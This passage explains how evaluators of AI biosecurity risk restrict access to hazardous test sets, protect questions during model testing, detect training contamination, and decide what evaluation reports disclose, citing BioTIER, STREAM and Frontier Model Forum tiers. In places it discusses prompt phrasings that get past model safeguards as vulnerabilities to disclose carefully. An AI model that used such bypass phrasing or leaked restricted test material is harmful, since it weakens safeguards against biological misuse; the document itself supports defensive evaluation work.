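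Proxy tasks have a different weakness, which is that a model's ability with a harmless organism may be higher or lower than its ability with a dangerous one, because it learns from what people have written about each. Ackerman and colleagues point out that much less has been published about laboratory work with the plague bacterium than with *E. coli*, but a lot has been published about the history of plague as a weapon. An evaluator cannot tell whether the proxy overstates or understates the model's ability without testing the dangerous organism, which the proxy was meant to avoid.

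Ackerman's team named real pathogens in B3, which has no answer key. They also made one version that replaces every pathogen's name with "Bacteria X" and another that also removes place names. These changes hide which agents and targets worry the evaluator, but they would not stop an attacker who already has a bacterium in mind.

Leaving out the answers makes a test slower to score, because experts have to judge every reply, and they disagree. Ackerman and colleagues discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale from the median, but report that this changed the medians by less than 2%. A multiple-choice test can be scored without experts, but its answer key must also be protected.

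No written test measures laboratory skill. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology-related laboratory work. The trial might have missed a real effect because so many people in both groups failed to complete the whole process, and there were signs of some benefit on individual steps. A model's score on safe written questions could therefore overstate what a beginner would achieve with its help.

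### Who can get a copy

BioTIER is SecureBio's test of whether models refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt passed three rounds of review. Marshall and colleagues divide the prompts by risk and recommend who should be able to get an answer from a model.

| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
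|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow range of topics with the highest risk | Nobody, apart from specially vetted biosecurity researchers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

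Even established biosecurity researchers would need further in-depth vetting for the Catastrophe Avoidance material, which they would use to check what a model can still do after its developer adds safeguards. The tiers are mainly a policy for what models should tell users, but they also offer a way to divide the file. A researcher studying excessive refusals needs only the 144 harmless prompts. SecureBio has also tagged every prompt that concerns a select agent, so it could remove those before sharing the rest.

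SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* offers the benchmark to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers through a gated request process. Under the paper's terms, applicants should have a track record in AI safety research. A test of refusals doesn't need correct answers, so an attacker with a stolen copy would learn what to ask but not the answers. The risk is mostly an attention hazard, meaning harm from pointing people to a danger they had overlooked.

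*BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026), a benchmark from researchers in China, measures how much technical detail a model's answers reveal. Its 480 prompts present each of 24 scenarios in 20 ways. The published templates are sanitised, with placeholders for the restricted organisms, materials and quantities, so outsiders can see how the test is built without getting the dangerous specifics. However, they cannot repeat it exactly, and two laboratories that filled in the placeholders differently would be running different tests.

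For each scenario, BioDisclose defines five critical details that would make an answer much more useful, so that human graders can check whether a reply includes them. The list of these details is never shown to models and may be the most sensitive part of BioDisclose. It would be close to an answer key, so an evaluator should keep it separate from the prompts.

SecureBio provides its Virology Capabilities Test free on request to any organisation with a track record in biosecurity or AI safety. Developers, universities and government agencies can qualify, subject to export restrictions. These terms are fairly generous, partly because SecureBio has made the content safer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The July 2026 release has 279 questions, down from 322 in the original.

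Beam's developer also reports running all 100 text questions in the July release of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so at least one developer has been able to use SecureBio's more sensitive test. SecureBio's terms for the virology test concern the requesting organisation, so the test's security depends heavily on how that organisation controls the file afterwards.

Some evaluators restrict test sets that are not dangerous. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) introduces VirBench, a test of how well AI agents retrieve virus data. The full set is available only on request, to keep the answers out of training data. Evaluators with hazardous test sets also have this reason for secrecy, and it applies even to questions that would be safe to publish.

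### An independent custodian

A small nonprofit may not be the best long-term keeper of its own files, because staff leave, funding runs out, and someone still has to answer access requests years after the project ends.

In October 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for redesigning proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as ricin, that got past the screening software of companies that make DNA. Other scientists needed the data and code to check the work, but an attacker could use the same files to evade screening. The team gave the files to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that now decides who can have them.

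According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a researcher who wants the files tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software, so an applicant may receive only some of it. Successful applicants sign an agreement tailored to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it.

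The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and it provides for a trusted successor to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and distribution indefinitely.

An evaluator could hand over an old test set to a custodian on the same terms. This would also let a developer whose model scored badly request the questions from the custodian instead of the evaluator. The main difficulties would be money and speed, since few evaluators can afford an endowment, and a committee that meets once a month would be too slow for a team with five days to test a model. This arrangement would work better for checking a published result than for running the original test. Export rules could also limit which foreign applicants receive the files.

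### Deciding who is a legitimate user

Whoever holds the files needs a consistent way to judge requests. The most detailed public criteria come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, whose four risk levels for biological AI tools came up earlier in connection with data access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out what a user should have to show before receiving a complete copy of a tool. Each level includes the checks from the level above it in the table.

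| Risk level | Who qualifies for a complete copy | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | None |
| 2 (low) | An identifiable, legitimate user | Email address or phone number; affiliation with a relevant institution or group |
| 3 (medium) | The same, with a reason to use the tool | A call or official identification; publications, conferences or a relevant employer; safety training if available |
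| 4 (high) | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | Funding documents, institutional oversight, or a colleague who knows the plans |

The paper presents these as examples for human reviewers to apply with judgment. Much of the approach comes from companies that make DNA, which often ask customers for more, such as written approval from their biosafety officer, when they order a sequence resembling a pathogen or toxin.

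Carter and Butchello wrote their criteria for tools, but they are easy to apply to test sets. The harmless part of BioTIER might fit level 2, and an answer key about a high-risk virus would belong in level 4. The framework also relaxes the requirements by one level for people who use a tool through an interface on someone else's computer, where the host can watch for odd behaviour. An evaluator could offer something similar by running the test on the applicant's model and returning only the scores. Many people who ask for a hazardous test set want to know how their model does on it and don't need to read it.

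Criteria like these favour people at famous universities. Several experts who advised Carter and Butchello wanted flexibility for newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South, and one insisted that a person should make the decision. This is a fair concern for evaluators too, because a virologist in Nairobi may have no Western co-authors and still be the best available judge of a question. More fundamentally, the checks establish identity and affiliation much better than intent. Marshall and colleagues raise that problem about access to models, and add that people can share or fake credentials.

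### The model has to read the questions

To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send its questions to the developer's server, even if it has never shared them with anyone before. Encryption protects the questions in transit, but the server must decrypt them before the model can process them. Cryptographers have methods for running a model on encrypted text, but these are still much too slow for routine use with the largest models.

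Testing can create many copies of the prompts. Marshall and colleagues put each of BioTIER's 542 prompts to 52 models ten times, making 281,840 submissions, and then repeated the test on four of the models. They had already used two of Google's models to check how well the prompts covered the subject. Three more models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, graded most of the replies, so a prompt meant for one developer could also reach the other companies with the answer.

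Zhu and colleagues avoided most of that second leak by scoring replies with a fixed program that checks for signs of technical disclosure, such as quantities and ordered steps. The program can run on the evaluator's own computer, but it does not determine whether the information is correct. For the most hazardous material, an evaluator could use such a program to sort the replies and then have its own experts read the worst ones.

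A developer that sees the test questions learns little about biology from those its model already answers correctly. The larger risks are that an intruder or a dishonest employee finds the questions in a log, or that the questions end up in training data and spoil the test. An evaluator that grades on its own computers never needs to send the developer the answer key. The developer's servers will still hold the model's replies, but not an expert's marks showing which ones are right.

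Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the exception because an evaluator can run them on a computer with no internet connection, where nobody else sees the questions. The largest models need expensive hardware, but the cost is well worth it when the material is very sensitive.

### Retention terms and isolated computers

The simplest protection with a closed model is a contract with no-retention terms, under which the developer agrees to delete prompts and replies as soon as the model has answered and not to use them for training. Evaluators should read the exceptions closely, because developers often reserve the right to keep conversations that their safety systems flag, and a hazardous test set is likely to trigger those systems repeatedly. The terms should also cover backups, debugging records and any outside company that hosts the model.

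Deleting all logs also has a drawback, because the developer then cannot tell whether someone at the evaluator used a model without safeguards for their own purposes. Anthropic could search 133 million unfiltered exchanges for misuse only because it had kept them. A reasonable compromise is for the evaluator to keep the full log, encrypted, and for the developer to record when each account was active and how much it was used. Investigators could then compare the two if they suspected misuse.

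An evaluator cannot easily verify that a developer has deleted test data, but isolated computing reduces how much the evaluator has to take on trust. In the basic version, the developer puts a copy of the model on a machine disconnected from the developer's ordinary logging and training systems. Only the testers can log in, and the storage is wiped after testing.

A more ambitious version uses chips that create an encrypted area of memory, often called a secure enclave, which the people who run the server should not be able to read. In a process called remote attestation, the chip also produces a signed statement of exactly which program is running. The evaluator checks this statement before sending anything. If the approved program can only pass questions to the model and return the replies, the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never gets the model's weights.

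A secure enclave is attractive because each organisation has a secret to protect from the other. But the evaluator has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and somebody has to inspect the approved program for flaws. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail could extract secrets from leading chips of this kind, using equipment costing less than $1,000 attached to a server's memory. The server in a model test usually belongs to the developer or its cloud supplier, which therefore has the physical access such an attack requires. A secure enclave protects much better against a curious employee or careless logging than against a developer determined to cheat.

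### Testing at the developer's office

An evaluator can also run its tests at the developer's site. The testers bring the questions on an encrypted drive, connect it to an isolated machine that runs the model, and take the drive away afterwards. The questions do not travel over the internet, and the testers can see who is in the room. Developers like this arrangement because an unreleased model stays in their building.

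During a visit, the developer still controls the machine, and evaluators have little chance of discovering hidden software that records the screen or copies the memory. Bringing their own laptop protects the questions only until they are entered into the model. Evaluators may also need to consult a remote specialist and be tempted to send a photograph of the screen, so it is safer to agree beforehand on how the specialist can help. The contract for the visit has to settle what evaluators may take away, since the developer may regard the model's replies as its own property.

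Testing on site therefore protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's. It makes sense for an evaluator whose questions are too dangerous to send to an ordinary account, but not so dangerous that it would be disastrous for the developer to have a copy.

### Detecting that a model has trained on the test

A common way to detect whether a test set has leaked is to put a canary string in every file. This is a long random series of characters that appears nowhere else. Cooperative developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. To check whether a model was trained on the test set, a tester can later give it the beginning of the string and ask it to continue.

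If the missing part contains 128 random bits, there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible continuations, so a model that produces the right one has almost certainly seen the string. An evaluator can also give each recipient a different string to identify who leaked a copy.

A model's failure to reproduce the canary string is much less informative than its success. A model can learn from a document without memorising every character, and the method fails if someone copies the questions without the string. A positive result can also mislead, because the string may have reached the model through a web page that discusses the benchmark without reproducing it. Testers usually leave the string out of their prompts because it could reveal to the model that it is being tested, so searching the developer's logs for the string will not find the questions.

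A marker string in a test set can help developers exclude it from training data, but does not guarantee that it stays out. BIG-bench, a large public collection of language tasks, carries such a string, yet OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of the collection had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

Held-back questions provide a second check. Marshall and colleagues kept some BioTIER prompts out of circulation so they could detect contamination later. Suppose an evaluator has 100 questions that have been used before and 100 equally difficult ones that have not, and a model gets 80% of the used questions right but only 60% of the new ones. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

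√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.063

The gap of 0.20 is more than three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the scores were 65% and 60%, the gap would be smaller than one standard error and the evaluator could conclude nothing from it. Mild contamination is therefore hard to detect with a set of this size. The held-back questions are no longer secret once the evaluator has sent them to a developer, so the evaluator needs a steady supply of new ones.

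### Hashed answers

Some evaluators may want outsiders to run a test without receiving the answer key. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to do this that works like password storage. A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is a fixed-length string that a mathematical function calculates from a text. Anyone can calculate the hash of a given text, but there is no practical way to recover the text from its hash.

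For a question *q* with correct answer *a*, the evaluator publishes the question and the value

h = H(q, a)

where H is the hash function. Someone with a candidate answer *b* calculates H(q, b). If the result equals h, the answer is right. Including the question in the calculation means that an attacker cannot prepare one table of hashed answers and use it against the whole test. Cryptographers call an ingredient like this a salt.

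Bricman's protocol also hides the answers from the organiser. Each expert writes questions and sends them to the organiser with only hashes of the answers. The organiser passes the questions to the other experts, who answer the ones they feel confident about and hash their answers in the same way. The organiser then keeps each question that enough experts answered, provided their hashes match. No file ever contains the complete answer key, so an intruder has less to steal.

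The weakness is guessing. A question with four options falls in at most four guesses, because the attacker hashes each option and sees which one matches. Bricman therefore wants questions with obscure but unambiguous answers, such as the standard name of a chemical. He also recommends a deliberately slow hash function. Suppose the attacker has a list of a million candidate answers and each hash takes one second on one processor:

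1,000,000 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 11.6 days

That is the longest the search could take, and on average it would take about half as long. Bricman describes settings that slow an ordinary processor core to about one hash per minute.

| Candidate answers | One second per guess | One minute per guess |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 17 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 1.9 years |

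These times are for one processor. An attacker who rented 1,000 of them could try all million candidates in about 17 minutes if each guess took one second, or 17 hours if each took one minute. The slower settings also use a lot of memory, which makes it more expensive to run many guesses at once. Honest testers hardly notice the delay, because they hash only one answer per question.

AI models make guessing easier, because an attacker can ask a model for its 100 most likely answers and hash only those. Bricman acknowledges this and replies that a model whose first 100 guesses include the answer already has some of the knowledge. That is true but understates the harm. An amateur with 100 plausible answers does not know which one is correct, and could find out by checking them against the published hash. Revealing only a total score would not solve the problem, because the attacker could change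 one answer at a time and see whether the total went up.

The method also leaves the questions public, so it does not reduce attention hazards. It cannot grade explanations either, because two experts who describe the same solution in slightly different words produce completely different hashes. This rules out most of the troubleshooting questions that biological evaluators value. The method suits short factual answers with many possible alternatives, but few of the most informative questions have answers like that.

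### Matching sequences in secret

Oblivious matching is another cryptographic method, with a narrower use. It lets an evaluator check whether a DNA sequence that a model designed during a test is on a custodian's list of dangerous sequences, without showing the custodian the sequence or seeing the list.

The method uses a large set of numbers, called a group, in which it is easy to raise a number to a power but practically impossible to work out which power somebody used. A public function H turns any sequence into a member of the group. The custodian chooses a secret number *k* and, for every sequence *s* on its list, stores H(s)^k. To check a sequence *x*, the evaluator and the custodian do the following:

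1. The evaluator picks a secret random number *r* and sends H(x)^r.
2. The custodian raises this to the power *k* and returns H(x)^(rk).
3. The evaluator cancels *r* by raising the result to the power 1/r, which leaves H(x)^k.
4. The evaluator compares H(x)^k with the stored values. A match means that *x* is on the list.

A toy example shows the cancellation. It uses remainders after division by 23, with H(x) = 4, r = 3 and k = 5. The evaluator calculates 4^3 = 64 and sends the remainder, 18. The custodian calculates 18^5 and returns the remainder, 3. The powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps, so "1/r" is 4, because 3 × 4 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 11. The evaluator then calculates 3^4 = 81, which leaves 12 after division by 23. This matches H(x)^k, since 4^5 = 1,024 also leaves 12.

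The custodian sees only H(x)^r, which reveals nothing about *x* because *r* is random and the value could have come from any sequence. The evaluator sees the stored values but cannot recover the sequences from them, and it cannot calculate H(s)^k for a new guess *s* without the custodian's help. SecureDNA, a free service that screens orders for synthetic DNA, uses a version in which several servers each hold part of the key, so an intruder has to break into more than one.

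The custodian still learns who is asking and how often. The evaluator learns whether each sequence matches, so a dishonest user could map the list by repeated guessing, and the custodian therefore needs to limit the number of queries. The list's secrecy also depends on keeping the key *k* secret. Many dangerous sequences are already in public databases, and a thief with both *k* and the stored values could run those databases through the calculation to find out which sequences the custodian considers dangerous.

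Evaluators could use the same exchange to look for contamination. A developer could check passages of its training data against an evaluator's questions without reading the questions or revealing the data. It would need to check an enormous number of passages, so it would probably start with documents about biology.

In both uses, the basic method finds only exact matches. Changing one letter of a sequence or one word of a question produces an unrelated value. A screening system can cut a long sequence into short overlapping pieces and store likely variants of each piece, but AI models are good at producing variants that nobody anticipated. Wittmann and colleagues found that redesigned proteins got past commercial screening. If a model's design produces no match, the evaluator still needs a biologist to look at it.

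## When an evaluation report is itself an information hazard

An evaluator can keep its questions and transcripts secure and still reveal their contents in its report. It has to publish something, because governments, customers and other evaluators cannot judge a model from a test they know nothing about. Developers and researchers have written two sets of guidance on what to include, one mainly to keep reports from revealing too much and the other mainly to keep them from revealing too little.

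### How a report can do harm

The most obvious danger is that a report reveals a method, for example by printing a model's correct advice on growing a virus. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) calls such specific details, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, a data hazard. Evaluators can usually cut these details without weakening the report, since readers need to know that the model answered correctly but seldom need to see the answer.

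A report may also describe a weakness that still works, such as a phrasing that gets past a model's filters, so it matters whether the developer fixes it before the report is published. People who find flaws in ordinary software often tell the manufacturer first and publish after a fixed period. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency may disclose a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the manufacturer, even if no fix exists. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, doubts that fixed deadlines suit biology, because a fix may take much longer or be impossible. He was writing about software that screens DNA orders, but the same doubt applies to open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall.

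Ackerman and colleagues kept their model's name secret because identifying the most useful model can also help an attacker. But secrecy spares a careless developer from criticism, and the developer's customers and regulators have good reason to want the name.

The attention hazard is the hardest danger to control because it can arise even when every fact in a report is already public. Bostrom points out that someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and that experts shorten the search by discussing the most potent ones. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. Japan took the Geneva Protocol's condemnation of biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought they worked, and al-Qaeda started its biological programme because of American concern about bioterrorism. Such motives are difficult to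 reconstruct, but the examples make it plausible that an evaluator could draw attention to a step in making a weapon that most people had overlooked, on a smaller scale, by revealing that it tested that step.

Redacting an evaluation report does not reliably remove the hazard. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

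Lewis and colleagues suggest weighing these dangers by asking how much a piece of information adds to what is already available, and whether it is one of the hardest pieces for an attacker to find. The answer depends on the attacker. A few skilled people would probably rediscover an easy fact, so publishing it adds little to the risk they pose. But not knowing that fact could be what stops a much larger number of unskilled people. Biological evaluators worry about both groups, so a finding that seems obvious to a virologist may still be unsafe to publish.

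Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it. A nervous evaluator could use that advice to justify withholding almost everything, which is one reason to have more specific rules.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The scheme, based on discussions with experts, sorts information into three tiers by who should receive it. Tier 1 is for the public. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers. Tier 3 is for those who need the information to reduce the risk, usually the model's developer and sometimes a government agency.

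| Tier | Item | What the evaluator discloses at this tier | Can the result change the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research question | What the test is meant to find out | No |
| 1 | Scientific domain | Biology, and perhaps a subfield such as virology | No, but groups may withhold the subfield |
| 1 | High-level methods | The type of test, with one redacted example from a question set | No |
| 1 | Methods for public benchmarks | Full details | No |
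| 1 | Participant profile | People's expertise in biology and experience with AI | No, but groups may give less detail |
| 1 | Models tested | Names | Yes |
| 1 | Task examples | Examples that contain nothing hazardous | Yes |
| 1 | Analysis method | How the evaluator calculated the scores | Yes |
| 1 | Main findings | Accuracy, human comparison and overall risk level | Yes |
| 1 | Results on public benchmarks | Full results | No |
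| 1 | Limitations | Weak statistics, bias or doubtful relevance | No |
| 2 | Full threat model | Who might attack, and how | Yes |
| 2 | In-depth methods | Study design and sensitive materials | No |
| 2 | Detailed analysis | What the results imply about particular risks | Yes |
| 2 | Model enhancements | Techniques that improved the model's performance | Yes |
| 3 | Specific vulnerabilities | How to exploit a particular model | Yes |
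| 3 | Training data | Data that made the model better at a biological test | No |
| 3 | Private data sets | Unpublished questions and similar material | No |

For eight of the 18 items, the tier can depend on what the test finds. For example, an evaluator would normally name the model and summarise its score, but should withhold both if they point to an exploitable weakness that the developer has not fixed. The evaluator can share the details of a weakness more widely after a fix, or after a period set in advance, such as 12 months. It can also tell a trusted network that some model has a weakness without saying which model or how to exploit the weakness.

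The Forum's advice on naming models is not entirely consistent. It advises evaluators to name a model that is already public, even at some risk, because outside specialists could then help with the problem. It also says not to publish the name if the results show that the model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Both instructions apply to a downloadable model with poor safeguards. Ackerman and colleagues chose secrecy in that situation, which seems right, because outside specialists could not fix the copies already in circulation.

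The Forum also reports that some experts think evaluators should be more open about every item when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may instead keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level.

### What a reader needs to know

The other set of guidance, STREAM, starts from the needs of someone trying to judge a test from the outside. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Two of its eight authors work at SecureBio and two at METR, so evaluators had a large part in it. It has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological question sets:

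- **Relevance to the threat (3):** which threat the test concerns, what score would show that the model has or lacks the capability, and an example question with an answer.
- **Construction and grading (9):** the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the replies, and how far graders agreed.
- **Elicitation (3):** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and what they did to get its best performance.
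- **Model performance (3):** average or maximum scores, the margin of error, and results under other test conditions.
- **Comparison (5):** how human experts did, under what conditions, or why the report has no human scores and what it uses instead.
- **Interpretation (5):** the conclusion about risk, what evidence would have changed it, a forecast of near-term progress, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

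A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. The score measures only the reporting, so a company could score well by fully describing a badly designed test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to decide whether a model is safe. The standard also does not fully cover uplift studies or open-ended expert testing, which need further information.

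*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most of the tests, two analysts made separate assessments before the group settled their disagreements. The companies could object before publication.

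Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly satisfied by at least one report, including eight that were fully satisfied. No report met the other seven. Individual tests did much worse. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met at least the minimum for 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for o3 and 11 of 23 for Opus 4. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's best performance, or a description of what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

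Some of the gaps could mislead readers. OpenAI tested o3 on an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks one correct answer instead of all of them. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so o3 looked no better. When SecureBio ran the harder version it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. Anthropic reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing whether they tested factual knowledge or planning.

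The graders had helped write the standard they applied, and all three reports came out before it existed, so developers could not have followed it. Their reporting may have improved since. But most of the examples are convincing without a scoring system, because a reader can see that the missing fact changes the meaning of the result.

### Where the two sets of guidance conflict

The two agree that the type of test, the human comparison and the study's limitations should be made public, and both accept a heavily redacted example question. The example from McCaslin and colleagues omits the pathogen, the gene and every step of the protocol, but a reader can still see that the task calls for a detailed laboratory plan.

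The sharpest conflict is over elicitation. STREAM says a report should describe the prompts, tools, extra training and computing limits in detail, because a low score means little if the testers hardly tried. The Frontier Model Forum puts this information in Tier 2 because it could show an attacker how to get more out of the model, though it acknowledges that many experts would prefer to publish it. In STREAM's invented example, a model averages 47.3% in the standard test and 63.7% with extra software to guide it, more computing, and the best of five attempts. Those details show readers that the first score understates the danger, but they also show an attacker what to add. The hazard is small in most cases, since AI developers already know these general techniques well, but it would be much greater if the improvement came from a trick specific to biology.

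An evaluator can describe its threat model publicly without revealing sensitive information, unless the attacker's route is itself sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the kind of attacker, the kind of misuse and the AI capability involved. Their example is a small group of novices with about $15,000 who lack laboratory skill and are trying to make one of the most dangerous select agents. This description identifies neither a pathogen nor a method, so an evaluator could publish it and keep the full threat model for Tier 2.

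STREAM also asks developers to forecast when a later model might cross a danger threshold. A published forecast gives governments and DNA companies time to prepare, but an attacker could also use it to estimate how long to wait. The Forum's tiers don't cover forecasts. Publishing a rough one seems reasonable, because defenders need the warning and anyone can already see that models are improving.

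### Confidential review

Some details are necessary to judge a test but unsafe to publish. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer or evaluator omit these from the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, which then makes a statement that appears in the report. Under STREAM, a report loses no points for omissions handled this way.

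The third party's statement would have to be fairly specific to be useful, since confirming only that experts had reviewed the work and were satisfied would add little. It could say which files the reviewer read, whether the testers made a serious effort to draw out the model's full capabilities, and whether anything omitted would change a reader's view of the conclusion. The public report should also say whether each omission protects the public or a company's trade secrets, because a reviewer may accept the first reason and doubt the second.

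Finding a reviewer may be difficult. Private evaluators often review reports for developers, but they need someone else to review their own. A rival evaluator would have the expertise but might be inclined to find fault. A government institute has fewer commercial interests, but it may have tested the same model, and cleared officials may need approval before publishing their views. If the reviewer is abroad, sending the file may require an export licence. Each reviewer also holds another copy of the material.

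NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes a forum for evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. Its members may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and may not share exact prompts, methods for defeating safeguards or weaknesses in particular models. Those limits make sense for a group that includes competitors and several governments, but they keep it from serving as a Tier 2 network, even though it brings together many of the right people. The group plans a common reporting template, which could make the public part of reports easier to compare.

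### One report with two possible results

Suppose a nonprofit tests an unreleased model with 150 private questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Human experts average 40%. Before the test, the nonprofit tells a government institute that a score below 25% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. One group of questions concerns a step that published threat assessments rarely mention.

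The model scores 18% in the first version. In the second, it scores 63%, does especially well on the neglected step, and answers almost anything when a tester phrases the request in a certain way. The table applies the Forum's guidance to both results, with some judgement where the guidance is general.

| Item | The model lacks the skill | The model has the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name | Public | Public after the developer fixes the weakness |
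| Overall result | Score, expert average and margin of error are public | Overall risk level is public after the fix; trusted reviewers see the rest |
| Example question | One redacted question | A harmless substitute, or none |
| Scores by topic | Public summary that leaves out the neglected step | Trusted reviewers only |
| Threat model | Public outline; trusted reviewers see the full version | Public outline; the full version stays mostly private |
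| How testers got the best performance | Public outline, with more detail than usual | Trusted reviewers only |
| Phrasing that defeats the safeguards | None found | Developer, and perhaps a government agency, until the fix or a set date |
| The 150 questions | Developer, evaluators or officials who need them | The same |

The first version is safer to publish but harder to prove. NTI notes that a low score helps rule out a capability only if the test could have detected it and the testers tried adequately to elicit it. An evaluator that reports 18% therefore needs to explain its elicitation thoroughly, although the Forum generally keeps that information from the public. The experts who want more openness about inability claims have a good argument here, because a description of techniques that failed to make a weak model useful gives an attacker little help.

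Even so, the first report should not mention the neglected step. This model cannot help with it, but another model or a textbook might. A good result makes it less dangerous to name the model, but does not reduce the attention hazard of mentioning the step.

The public part of the second report would, by itself, fail many of STREAM's criteria. Readers would learn that the model is dangerous but could not tell whether the questions were sensible or the grading was fair. A false alarm could delay a useful model or harm its developer, so the confidential reviewer has to check this version as skeptically as the first.

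### What silence reveals

A policy of withholding only bad results partly defeats itself. If an evaluator publishes a full report whenever a model lacks a capability and stays silent whenever it has one, anyone who understands the policy can read the silence. Evaluators sometimes withhold harmless reports too, perhaps to protect trade secrets, and this makes silence harder to interpret. Suppose that one in five models has the capability, that the evaluator withholds every report on those models, and that it also withholds a share *w* of the harmless ones. The chance that a missing report hides the capability is:

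0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8*w*)

| Share of harmless reports withheld | Chance that a missing report hides the capability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

Withholding a report gives no hint that it contains something hazardous only if the evaluator withholds every report, but then the public learns nothing from any of them. Withholding half the harmless reports would lose a lot of useful information, and a missing report would still be a fairly strong hint of a hazard.

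The Forum avoids the worst of this problem because it generally wants the overall risk level made public. Once readers know from a report that a model is dangerous, they learn nothing more from the report being short. But an omission can still show where the finding lies. An evaluator might name the subfield in nine reports and write only "biology" in the tenth, or compare six models and name only five. The Forum allows both omissions when the results are sensitive, and an attentive attacker could use either to narrow their search.

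The natural remedy is to decide what to publish before knowing the results. STREAM already encourages something similar for conclusions by asking whether the evaluator chose its danger thresholds before the test and registered them publicly or with a credible third party, so that nobody can move them after seeing the score. An evaluator could register its disclosure rules at the same time. It might commit to publishing the model's name, the overall result and the reviewer's statement by a certain date, and to withholding scores by topic and the full threat model whatever they show.

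In the invented case, this would work well for the neglected step. No report would break down the scores, so the omission would look the same whether the score was 18% or 63%. It would work less well for the dangerous phrasing. If the evaluator had promised to publish the model's name and result within 30 days but the developer needed 60 to fix the fault, the evaluator would have to break its promise or put the public at risk. The promise could include an exception for unfixed faults, but using the exception would reveal that the evaluator had found one. Delaying every report by 60 days would prevent this, but the harmless reports would then come out after many customers had begun using the models.

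A developer can also reveal a result through its behaviour. If it postpones a release or suddenly adds a new filter for questions about viruses, outsiders may guess why, whatever the report contains. Fixed rules also depend on the evaluator's contractual right to publish.

Fixed rules therefore make most sense for details that reveal where a danger lies, such as the subfield, the topic scores and the choice of example. An evaluator loses little by treating these the same way every time. For faults that need fixing, it is better to allow exceptions and have the outside reviewer record them. The reviewer could publish a yearly count without naming the models, so the public could see how often an evaluator used the exception.

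### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to publish dangerous biology with the details removed failed largely because nobody had arranged a way to share those details. It concerned H5N1 bird flu, which has killed about half the people with confirmed infections but does not spread easily between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for people. The two laboratories submitted papers on the work to *Science* and *Nature*.

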